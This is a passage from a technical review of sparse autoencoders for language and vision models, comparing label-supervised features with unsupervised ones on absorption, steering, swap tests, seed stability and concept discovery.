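Here $M$ is a list of sizes, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, and $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. The smallest set has to reconstruct the whole input with few features, so it tends to learn general concepts, and the larger sets can add detail.

In the earlier example, suppose the small set contains the mammal feature and only the large set contains the cow feature. With separate features, the small set reconstructs the mammal part of a cow and has an error of 1. With absorbed features, the mammal feature is off, so the small set reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. The large set has no error in either case. The nested loss therefore penalises absorption, which does not change the ordinary reconstruction error.

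In SAEBench, a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK had worse reconstruction than top-k and BatchTopK, but it had the best scores on five of the eight measures when between 40 and 200 features were active: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. It was also the only design whose ability to separate concepts generally improved with width. The advantage often disappeared above 200 active features, and on Pythia-160M the improvement in spurious correlation removal did not appear. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

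In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that Matryoshka training solves only part of the problem. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on image data and looked for pairs of features in which one was a more specific version of the other, such as "tennis" and "tennis racket". Besides the absorption already described, which switches the general feature off, they found a soft form in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens.

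The cow example can produce this too. Suppose an input is $p + sc$, where $s$ is the strength of "cow", and the cow feature writes $c + 0.5p$ instead of $c$. The mammal feature then needs an activation of only $1 - 0.5s$, which falls as $s$ rises, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The nested loss penalises this only weakly. If the mammal activation falls from 1 to 0.9, the small set's error on a cow rises from 1 to 1.01. This may be one reason why Matryoshka training reduced the hard form of absorption but remained vulnerable to the soft form.

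One of the study's two Matryoshka designs, which nests sets of features, learned mostly abstract features, with little difference between general and specific ones. The other, which nests the number of active features, learned hierarchies with more than two levels. A third design, which builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder, activated general and specific features together as intended, but the hierarchy had little meaning, and the supposedly specific features were often more abstract than the general ones. Grandien and colleagues suggest that preventing both forms of absorption may require weaker sparsity constraints, since a less sparse autoencoder with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

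## Whether an aligned feature shows what the model uses

A supervised feature can match its concept perfectly even if the concept does not affect the network's output. The supervision loss trains the encoder to recover a label from the activation vector, which can contain information that later layers never use. Top-k features have a related weakness, since the reconstruction error doesn't measure how later layers use the vector either. But top-k features are not trained to match a concept that a researcher chose in advance.

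### The probe objection

Without its reconstruction error, Zhang and McCoy's supervised autoencoder would be a linear probe, with one row of weights per concept, a softmax and a cross-entropy loss. Reconstruction adds a decoder and adjusts the rows somewhat, but they still learn from the labels as a probe's weights would. So a reserved feature can probably learn to follow almost any concept that a linear probe can detect.

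A feature can align with a concept that the network doesn't use. Suppose that, after GPT-2 has been trained, a researcher randomly divides 1,000 people into two groups and reserves a feature for one of them. GPT-2 cannot be using this grouping, because the grouping did not exist during training. But a linear classifier with 768 inputs can fit almost any random split of 1,000 vectors, so the feature could learn to recognise the group's members from traces of their names. It might still recognise them when the questions about them are reworded.

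*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) turned this idea into a test. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe has to memorise the labels. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task, such as identifying parts of speech, minus its accuracy on the control task. Selectivity here describes a probe, not a feature that responds to only one concept. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers but more selective.

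Other researchers dispute what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions penalising probes for memorising, since learning a language involves memorising many words, and recommends more complex probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probed network had random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

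A control task helps determine whether a probe found the information in the activations or memorised the labels. But even information in the activations may have no effect on the output, so neither side of this dispute settles whether the network uses a concept.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge in *AlignSAE* that "the one-to-one slot mapping is a product of the supervised training objective", so GPT-2 may represent the relations differently. They also propose checking whether GPT-2 is using a relation by observing whether the feature reserved for that relation is active. But an active feature shows only that the encoder can detect the relation.

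As GPT-2 learned to answer two-step questions in the paper's own experiments, the alignment of the reserved features reached its maximum well before accuracy on held-out questions rose. For part of the training, the features could identify relations that the network could not yet reliably use to answer new questions.

### The swap test

The usual reply to the probe objection is to intervene. If later layers use a direction to represent a concept, adding that direction should change the output in a predictable way. Yang and colleagues' swap test does this with the decoder direction $d_j$ of a relation other than the one in the question:

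$$x' = x + \alpha d_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $\alpha$ the strength of the intervention. GPT-2 then runs its remaining layers on $x'$ and generates an answer. Over $M$ trials, the success rate is

$$S(\alpha) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{a}_m = g(p_m, r_m)\}$$

where $\hat{a}_m$ is the answer, $p_m$ the person in the question, $r_m$ the relation that was swapped in, and $g(p, r)$ the correct fact. For example, the question "Where did Thomas Heath Stafford go to college?" should produce his date of birth when the birth-date direction is added. GPT-2 did answer "2, March, 1981", which is correct.

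This criterion is hard to meet because the same birth-date direction is used for all 1,000 people, so it cannot contain Stafford's date. GPT-2 has to combine the added direction with the name already in its activations. A direction that only made dates more likely would almost never produce the right date.

At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. At layer 0, the best rate was 4%. Many of the wrong answers at layer 6 were still of the right type: 75.3% at strength 2 and 83.0% at strength 10. In one case, GPT-2 named the wrong field of study, answering "Geography" instead of "Physical Therapy".

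Across all swaps, successful or not, the answer had the right type about 96% of the time at strength 2 and 87% at strength 10. Strong interventions therefore still changed the kind of answer, but the answer usually no longer matched the person. GPT-2's layers rescale their input to a standard size, so adding a very large vector shrinks the rest of the input, probably including the traces of the name.

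The abstract of *AlignSAE* reports a 94.8% success rate for one-relation questions, which is higher than the best result in the main experiments, 84.7% at layer 6 and strength 2. Two appendices repeat the 94.8%, but neither they nor the abstract gives a layer or strength for it. The figure also differs from the 96% that would result from counting every answer of the right type as a success. The 84.7% is safer to cite because its setting is known.

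It is unclear which procedure produced the published rates, because one appendix gives the same peak of 85% but describes a different intervention. This intervention sets the original relation's feature to zero, sets the new one to $\alpha$, and replaces the activation vector with the decoder's output, which discards the reconstruction error. The formula above keeps both the original relation's feature and the reconstruction error.

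The swaps were also run on a GPT-2 whose fine-tuning included questions about the same six relations. This training rewarded the model for distinguishing the concepts that the autoencoder later received as labels. The results are good evidence that the fine-tuned GPT-2 responds to these directions as relations, but they provide little evidence about whether the original GPT-2 did.

### Questions with two relations

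Swaps succeeded far less often on two-step questions such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?". The reserved features identified the relation perfectly at both steps, but the best swap success rate was 7.86%, at a strength of about 50. An autoencoder with the same architecture but no labels reached about 1.5% to 2.7%. *AlignSAE* reports that the supervised version was four times as successful in its main text, but 2.9 times in an appendix.

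Both descriptions overstate the result. The dataset has 60 people, so naming one at random would succeed 1.7% of the time. The unsupervised autoencoder's success rate was close to that, and the supervised one failed on more than nine swaps in ten. Yang and colleagues suggest that changing one vector at one layer is not enough, because GPT-2 also uses earlier positions in the question to find the second person. A failed swap can therefore mean that the intervention missed most of the places where the network holds a concept.

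The AlignSAE paper also tests a linear probe, which classified the relations with almost 100% accuracy. To swap a relation, the researchers subtracted the probe's weights for the original relation from the activation vector and added its weights for the new one. This succeeded less often than adding AlignSAE's decoder directions.

A small example shows how a perfect probe can give a poor direction for intervention. Suppose that an activation vector has two entries, where $c$ is the strength of a concept and $n$ the strength of an unrelated property:

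$$x = (c + n,\; n)$$

The best way to detect the concept is to subtract the second entry from the first, so the probe's weights are (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the vector also lowers the second entry, which changes the unrelated property. Adding (1, 0) changes only the concept.

A supervised autoencoder can learn both directions. For example, its concept feature can have the encoder row (1, −1) and the decoder direction (1, 0), while a second feature, with encoder row (0, 1) and decoder direction (1, 1), reconstructs the unrelated property. The decoder can learn these directions because it is trained on reconstruction rather than on the labels. This gives a supervised autoencoder an advantage over a probe for interventions, though the measured advantage is small because success rates on two-relation questions are low.

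### Steering with Guided Sparse Autoencoders

Härle and colleagues tested control over ordinary text, which has no single correct answer. They scaled a reserved feature's decoder direction to the length of the activation vector and added it to the activations of Llama 3 8B. The sign of the steering strength determines whether the intervention adds or suppresses the concept. Their score averages a classifier's rating of whether the intended change occurred and a language model's rating of grammar and coherence.

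| Method | Less toxicity | Shakespearean style | Both at once | Fewer privacy violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Unsupervised autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided Sparse Autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The guided version improves on the unsupervised one by 0.02 to 0.08. DiffVec, which computes a steering vector from labelled examples without an autoencoder, comes within 0.01 of the guided version on toxicity and equals it on the combined task. The labels clearly help with style and privacy, but DiffVec achieves much of the steering effect without learning sparse features.

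These scores are also weaker evidence about the network's own concepts than a successful swap, which requires GPT-2 to produce one particular fact. A direction that made Llama's text blander would reduce toxicity even if Llama did not represent toxicity along that direction. The classifier would score the result as a success, and the language judge would give it a low score only if the text became incoherent.

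### Unsupervised features chosen with labels

How supervised features compare with unsupervised ones depends heavily on how researchers choose the unsupervised features. Guo and colleagues tested this with *TaxoSAE*, the stack of autoencoders for specific and general concepts. In one baseline, they assigned each concept an arbitrary feature from an autoencoder trained without labels. In another, they used labels after training to pick the feature whose average activation on the concept most exceeded its average on any other concept at the same level.

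| Features | People, specific | People, middle level | Animals, specific | Animals, middle level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupervised, arbitrary choice | 2.2% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| Unsupervised, chosen with labels | 81.8% | 12.2% | 40.5% | 25.5% |
| TaxoSAE | 84.7% | 41.8% | 43.6% | 27.6% |

On specific concepts, choosing features with labels after training worked nearly as well as training with labels. The differences of about three percentage points are within the variation Guo and colleagues found between training runs. Training with labels helped much more with the middle-level concepts about people. It also helped more on a second language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. There, swaps of specific relations succeeded 60.5% of the time with TaxoSAE and 44.1% with the chosen unsupervised features, but the Qwen results come from a single training run.

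The two kinds of features differed more clearly under suppression. When Guo and colleagues suppressed an unsupervised feature chosen for a middle-level concept, GPT-2's average accuracy on questions about the other concepts fell to 60% for people and 43% for animals. It stayed above 90% when they suppressed TaxoSAE's features. The unsupervised features could switch an answer to a new concept, but they were less specific to that concept than TaxoSAE's features were.

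Swapping specific relations succeeded 5.5% of the time with the flat design, which put all levels into one autoencoder, and 84.7% of the time with the stack. Both designs used activations from the same layer of the same fine-tuned GPT-2, so the difference must come from the features and the edits. A low success rate is therefore poor evidence that a network does not use a concept.

Features can identify a relation perfectly yet give little control over it, and the gap varies by layer. Guo and colleagues trained a separate stack at each layer of GPT-2 for the dataset about people. After the second layer, the reserved features identified the specific relation perfectly, but swaps succeeded only 11.4% of the time. Success rose to 84.7% at layer 6 and fell to 53.5% after the last layer, while identification stayed perfect or nearly perfect. Swaps at early layers may fail because later layers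 can still copy the original relation from words earlier in the question, which the swap does not change.

### Indirect object identification

A better test starts from a task that a network already performs without special training and that researchers partly understand. In one such task, called indirect object identification, GPT-2 can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 does this. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions, detect which name is repeated and where it occurs. Others then avoid that name and copy the remaining one to the output.

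Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built supervised features from three properties in this account: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John), and which of them comes first. They used plain averages instead of training an autoencoder. For Mary as the indirect object, the feature's direction is

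$$u_{\text{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

This is the same calculation as for the ideal supervised decoder on the template sentences. With enough data, the directions for a property shrink to zero if no linear probe could detect it, so the method cannot invent a property that is absent from the activations. An edit from Mary to Mike subtracts one direction and adds another:

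$$x' = x - u_{\text{IO=Mary}} + u_{\text{IO=Mike}}$$

To judge the edit, Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 on the sentence with Mike in place of Mary and inserted the resulting activations into the original run. An edit counted as accurate if it led to the same next word as this replacement. They edited whole groups of attention heads because changing a single head often had no visible effect. The supervised edits were accurate more than 80% of the time.

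An unsupervised autoencoder has no feature assigned to Mary. The researchers therefore searched for a small set of active features to remove from the original activation vector $x_s$, and another to add from the vector $x_t$ of the changed sentence:

$$\min_{R,\,A} \left\lVert x_s - \sum_{i \in R} z_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} z'_i d_i - x_t \right\rVert_2, \qquad |R \cup A| \le k$$

Here $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the activations of feature $i$ on the two sentences, and $k$ limits the number of features changed. The researchers also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removed. This guards against a trivial solution in which an autoencoder has one feature for every combination of names and their order. Exchanging two such features would change the indirect object, but by replacing the sentence's entire representation.

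The first unsupervised autoencoders, which used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, did much worse than the supervised features. Autoencoders trained on sentences from the task could be used to change the word order and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but this required editing more features than with the supervised ones. Autoencoders trained on general web text often required editing 32 or more features, and performed about as well as task-trained autoencoders whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training.

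The study also found that unsupervised training can miss a property that GPT-2 uses. In one attention head, removing the indirect object's name changed GPT-2's preference for the correct answer about as much as removing the subject's name. The autoencoders reliably learned features for individual indirect objects but hardly any for individual subjects. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, so they contributed more to the reconstruction error. When the researchers shortened them, more subject features appeared.

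### What changed in the follow-up

A month later, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, reported that unsupervised features could come close to the supervised ones. The task, the network and the supervised directions were the same as before. They had changed three things about the unsupervised autoencoders:

- They trained them better, with improved methods for reviving inactive features and a different learning-rate schedule.
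- For each location in GPT-2, they chose the L1 weight and training checkpoint whose edits came closest to the activations from the changed sentence. The first study had chosen autoencoders mainly by sparsity and by how well their reconstructions preserved GPT-2's performance.
- They added gated autoencoders and, in an update, top-k autoencoders.

They also limited each edit to removing one feature and adding another, as a supervised edit does. Gated autoencoders did much better than the original design under this limit.

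The top-k result is more convincing because top-k autoencoders beat the gated design in most tests with less room for tuning. Makelov and colleagues set k = 3, to match the three properties, but still chose the L1 weight of the other designs for each location. They used only the last epoch of training for every design. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, concluded that top-k autoencoders "can almost match supervised features" in the quality of their edits.

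The weak results in the first study therefore came largely from the choice of design, training and checkpoint. But the comparison still favours unsupervised features, because the search can choose different features for every sentence while the supervised method always uses the same direction for Mary. When the researchers instead chose the features that best matched the labels for each name, performance fell noticeably. In this version, gated autoencoders did better than top-k at changing the indirect object.

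The conference version of *Towards Principled Evaluations* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) confirmed that gated and especially top-k autoencoders trained on sentences from the task were competitive with supervised features when the search for features was unrestricted. Autoencoders trained on web text, which used the original ReLU design, still did worse. It is uncertain how well a general-purpose top-k autoencoder would do, since it has to represent far more than two names and their order.

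Later results from Guo and colleagues are consistent with this. An unsupervised autoencoder trained on narrow data can contain features that control a specific concept almost as well as supervised features do, but researchers need labels or matched sentences to find them. Supervision is more useful when researchers want the same feature to work every time, or want to change a general concept without affecting other concepts.

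### What a successful swap establishes

When a swap produces the right fact about the right person, later layers must respond to the added direction much as they respond to the new relation. This resolves the probe objection for the feature's decoder direction. But alignment scores measure the encoder, which the swap formula does not use.

Suppose a concept changes two entries of an activation vector from 0 to 1, and later layers use only the first. A feature with encoder row (0, 1) and decoder direction (1, 1) detects the concept perfectly and reconstructs both entries. Adding its decoder direction changes the output, so swaps succeed. But the feature detects the concept only from the second entry, which later layers ignore, so adding (0, 1) to the vector would activate the feature without changing the output. If something unrelated to the concept altered the second entry, the feature's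 activation would be misleading about what the network was doing.

A successful swap also does not show that the network divides its activations into the same units as the autoencoder, because different sets of features can control the same behaviour. In the follow-up on indirect object identification, the gated autoencoders edited GPT-2 better than the original ones, although their features were somewhat less similar to the supervised directions. For word order, neither design's features were very similar to the supervised directions, and Makelov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoders split the property into several features.

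Removing information tests more directly whether the network depends on it. Makelov and colleagues replaced each activation vector with the average vector plus the reconstruction error:

$$x' = \bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$$

This removes what the features captured about the particular sentence and keeps everything they missed. If GPT-2 could still identify the indirect object, it would have to be using information outside the features. With the supervised features, performance fell nearly as far as when the researchers replaced the whole vector with its average. The task-trained autoencoders also did well on this test, even with the original ReLU design, which had struggled with edits. The autoencoders trained on web text did not do well.

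The test covers all the features together, so it does not show which of them represents a concept. To test a single feature reserved for a concept, one can subtract only its contribution, $z_j d_j$, and check whether the network can still answer questions about that concept. If it can't, but still answers questions about other concepts, the network depends on that feature's contribution.

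## Concepts that nobody has labelled

A supervised autoencoder reserves features only for concepts that someone listed before training. The best argument for training without labels is that a network may use a concept nobody thought to list.

### Known and unknown concepts

In a position paper first posted in 2025, Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline, than to detecting known ones, such as mentions of dogs in a text.

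Two large evaluations tested sparse autoencoders on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that read an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that read Gemma 2 9B's activations directly, even with few examples or noisy labels. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting, detected the concepts better than autoencoders did, and prompting and fine-tuning steered the model better. The detection results are unsurprising, since features computed from an activation vector cannot contain information that the vector lacks.

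Results are better on unknown concepts. Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on text embeddings, selected the features that predicted an outcome such as clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and the model ended that line with "rabbit". Few people would have thought to label this concept before looking at the line. The model had apparently planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this.

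Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a feature for direct requests is active on only half the headlines that contain one. It would be a poor detector, but once it has suggested the idea, a researcher can label the headlines and test directly whether requests attract clicks. This test only catches false discoveries. It cannot reveal a concept that the autoencoder never learned, and which concepts the autoencoder learns depends partly on chance.

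### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other and counted the two as shared if their encoder rows and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

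The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the nearest feature in a second run was unrelated. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run would find. The features learned by top-k autoencoders depended more on the random seed than those learned with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity.

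Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pair the $n$ features of two autoencoders so as to maximise the average similarity of the decoder directions:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \cos\big(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\big) \right|$$

Here $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. Top-k autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M scored 0.80, and top-k and BatchTopK scored highest of the seven designs compared.

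The two sets of numbers are less contradictory than they look. If 80% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.2, the average would be 0.80 even though a fifth of the features had no real counterpart. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each design, and their autoencoders were half as wide. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched across seeds fell sharply with width, from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. None of this explains why top-k was more consistent than L1 training in one study and less consistent in the other.

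Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for top-k. Any two autoencoders that reconstruct perfectly must contain the same features, apart from order and scale, provided that every input is an exact sum of k directions, different combinations of directions always give different sums, and the data cover enough combinations. Real autoencoders leave part of the variance unexplained, so the guarantee does not apply to them. In a test with 16 known directions in eight dimensions, top-k recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for L1 training.

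That success depends on how many directions there are to recover. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested top-k on artificial data with 768 dimensions. It recovered the true directions almost perfectly when there were 3,072 of them (an average similarity of 0.98) and hardly at all when there were 12,288 (0.18). They then replaced the encoder with a search for the best activations for each input. On vision and language models, this made decoder directions 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six ordinary designs, and activations 35.9% more consistent. However, the search is slow, a problem top-k selection had avoided, and it again raises Bricken and colleagues' concern about recovering information that the network itself cannot access.

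### Which features are stable

An average over all features hides large differences between them. In Song and colleagues' top-k autoencoders, the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts, while the most common had 0.96.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears across runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones often responded to spelling or punctuation, and 38.9% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

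The unstable features together span much the same part of the activation space in each run, so they are not pure noise. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional region with features along its three axes. Another may have a feature that points equally along all three, with a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to each. No single feature in the first autoencoder matches it closely, although both autoencoders describe the same region.

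Training dozens of autoencoders to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single top-k run. On Pythia-70M with k = 64, 64% of features had a match in both of two other runs. A classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single statistic, at 82%, was how close a feature's decoder direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to allow more alternative choices.

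Crowding might make accidental matches more likely, so they compared the features' activations on the same text. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature and its second-best match had almost no correlation. The method worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models without new stability labels. But stability fell sharply at k = 256, where only 3.4% of all features were stable, and only about 16% of those that were regularly active.

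Features with matching directions may still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes testing whether removing either of two matched features has the same effect on the network's output. On DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders can function well without reproducible features. So neither reconstruction nor cosine similarity is enough to show that another training run would reproduce a discovery.

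When looking for unexpected concepts, it helps to know which features are stable across training runs, but the unstable ones are worth keeping if the concept may be rare. Unstable features have little effect on GPT-2's predictions on average, but an average can hide an effect on rare behaviour. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new autoencoder from the most reproducible features of several runs, and after brief tuning it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one. This gives a more dependable set of features, but it may leave out rare concepts.

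### What labels leave out

Labels are easy to produce for Zhang and McCoy's template sentences, because the program that writes each sentence fills in its subject, verb and object. For ordinary text, people or another model must add the labels. These can still be wrong, as with the striped bird whose label was missing in Klotz and colleagues' data, or too coarse, as with toxicity in Härle and colleagues' work.

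A harder problem is that the network may divide the subject differently from the people who wrote the labels. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, describe one form of this. Two labelled concepts and one unlabelled direction are frustrated if their similarities have inconsistent signs:

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\, S_{lj})$$

Here $Z_{rl}$ is the similarity between the labelled concepts $r$ and $l$, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ are their similarities to an unsupervised direction $j$ from a sparse autoencoder. If both concepts point the same way as $j$, we would expect them to point the same way as each other. The similarities give more weight to directions in activation space that affect a particular prediction, such as whether a headline is sarcastic.

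In the sarcasm example, the labels are positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other. A third concept, the intensity of the sentiment, goes with both. Suppose the two labelled concepts have a similarity of −0.2 and each has a similarity of 0.6 to an intensity direction. The product of the two similarities to intensity is +0.36, which has the opposite sign to −0.2, and the strength of the frustration is 0.36. Someone who thinks of sentiment as a single scale from negative to positive does not treat intensity as a separate concept.

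Parisini and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on about 28,000 news headlines. One had labels for positive and negative sentiment, and the other also had a label for intensity. Frustration between positive and negative sentiment was lower in the model with the intensity label, while cosine similarity showed no difference. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The researchers already knew about intensity and had left it out of the first model on purpose. With an unknown concept, a high frustration score would only point to an unsupervised direction that someone still had to interpret.

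### An unlabelled beetle

Labels can extend to some concepts that were absent from training. Guo and colleagues tested this with the stacked autoencoders of *TaxoSAE*. Its training data included honeybees but not beetles. If its insect feature represents insects in general, it should also respond to questions about beetles.

GPT-2 was given 100 questions about each of 24 new animals, four from each of the six classes. TaxoSAE's class feature was correct for 63.9% of the questions, compared with 26.0% for unsupervised features chosen with labels and 16.7% for chance. The gain of 37.9 percentage points over the unsupervised features is TaxoSAE's largest on unseen concepts. On 24 new relations between people and facts, TaxoSAE identified the correct group 91.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the unsupervised features.

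Beetle questions activated the insect feature, but accuracy varied widely between animals. TaxoSAE was correct on at least 99% of the questions for half of the 24 animals, and most of the errors involved a few animals, including sparrows, owls and ants. Wording also affected the results. TaxoSAE mostly classified questions about a person's advisor as questions about immediate family, perhaps because both begin with "who is".

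The lowest autoencoder in the stack has no feature for "none of these". It usually assigned a new animal to the feature for a close relative, such as a pig to "cow" or a newt to "salamander". Its strongest score for a new animal was only about half as high as for familiar animals, so a threshold could flag many of these cases. Similarly, no class feature at the higher levels would be right for a spider, which belongs to none of the six classes. TaxoSAE can place a new concept under a category that someone supplied, but it cannot detect that a category is missing.

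### Adding chosen concepts to discovered ones

A combined design can keep discovered features and add the concepts they miss. One example is the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder, a pruned autoencoder for image models that Kulkarni and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026.

Two problems with the original autoencoder motivated the changes. Only 18.8% of its features scored above average on both interpretability and steering, close to the 17.0% expected if the two scores were unrelated, so easily interpreted features were hardly more likely than others to be good for steering. The autoencoder also lacked features for many concepts. It had a best-matching feature for 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts in a standard visual collection, but for only 72.8% and 55.3% of two larger lists related to the images it was trained on.

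Three losses train the features added after pruning. The first is the reconstruction error, and the other two use CLIP's concept scores $\hat{y}$ as targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}(c, \hat{y}), \quad c = E(x - b) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{st}}(\hat{c}, \hat{y}), \quad \hat{c} = E(\hat{x} - b)$$

$E$ is the encoder for the new concepts, $x$ the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $b$ the shared bias. The interpretability loss trains only the encoder, so that it detects the concepts in $x$. The steering loss trains only the decoder, so that the same encoder can detect them in $\hat{x}$. Top-k selection lets at most five new features contribute to each reconstruction. But the steering loss measures only whether the encoder can detect the concept in $\hat{x}$, and a later network may respond to something else. Adding the steering loss improved steering by just 2.9%.

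Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steering. These are relative improvements over the original autoencoder, averaged over three models and two measures of each property. The gains calculated from their published scores are:

| Model | Output | Interpretability | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Text | +33.0% | +27.5% |
| LLaVA-MORE | Text | +29.0% | +7.0% |
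| UnCLIP | Images | +34.3% | +2.1% |
| Average | | +32.1% | +12.2% |

The steering average is lower than the published one because the published gain for LLaVA-MORE, 14.0%, is the sum of the gains on its two steering scores (7.3% and 6.8%) instead of their average. With this corrected, most of the steering improvement comes from one model. The interpretability gain is more even across models, but one of its two measures uses a CLIP model to match features to concepts, much as the training targets do.

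### Reserving a place during the network's own training

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) changes how a network learns so that a chosen concept ends up in a known place, whereas the methods above analyse a network that has already been trained. The experiments train a tiny network to compress colours into four or five numbers and reconstruct them. An extra loss pulls examples labelled "red" towards one fixed direction, and the network learns its own arrangement for everything else. The method needed about 83 noisy labels among 96,064 training examples, or 0.09%.

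*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that this was enough to suppress red temporarily. Removing the red component from the network's activations spoiled red, damaged orange somewhat and left unrelated colours intact. Permanent removal was harder, because the network had also used the red direction for other colours, and deleting its weights damaged cyan too. The researchers solved this with further losses that push all examples away from the direction early in training and allow red to be represented there later. Deleting the weights then removed red without measurable harm to cyan.

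Assigning a concept to one direction again did not keep the concept out of other directions, as also happens when reserved features are trained without a decorrelation loss. The method is promising where labels are rare, but nobody has yet shown that it works in a language model, where a concept can also reach the output through other tokens or through connections that bypass the reserved direction.

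### Choosing for a task

An auditor looking for unexpected behaviour cannot list the labels in advance, so unsupervised features are the natural choice. It makes sense to train several autoencoders with different seeds and to test each promising concept directly on new examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Many interpretable features appear in only one run, so finding nothing suspicious would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

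Monitoring a known concept requires labels. A linear probe on the activations is the obvious first choice, because it takes little compute and the results on the 113 detection tasks don't suggest that unsupervised features would do better. A reserved feature makes more sense when a direction is also needed to intervene on the same concept. Either kind of monitor needs regular tests on unfamiliar inputs, since a classifier without a "none" option will assign them to one of its existing categories.

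Prompting and fine-tuning are strong alternatives to any autoencoder for editing a known behaviour. If the edit has to act on the network's activations, the swap tests by Guo and colleagues suggest that supervised features are better mainly for general concepts. An auditor who finds a specific, harmful concept in an unsupervised autoencoder can therefore try editing with its feature first, and collect labels for a supervised autoencoder if the edit has side effects.
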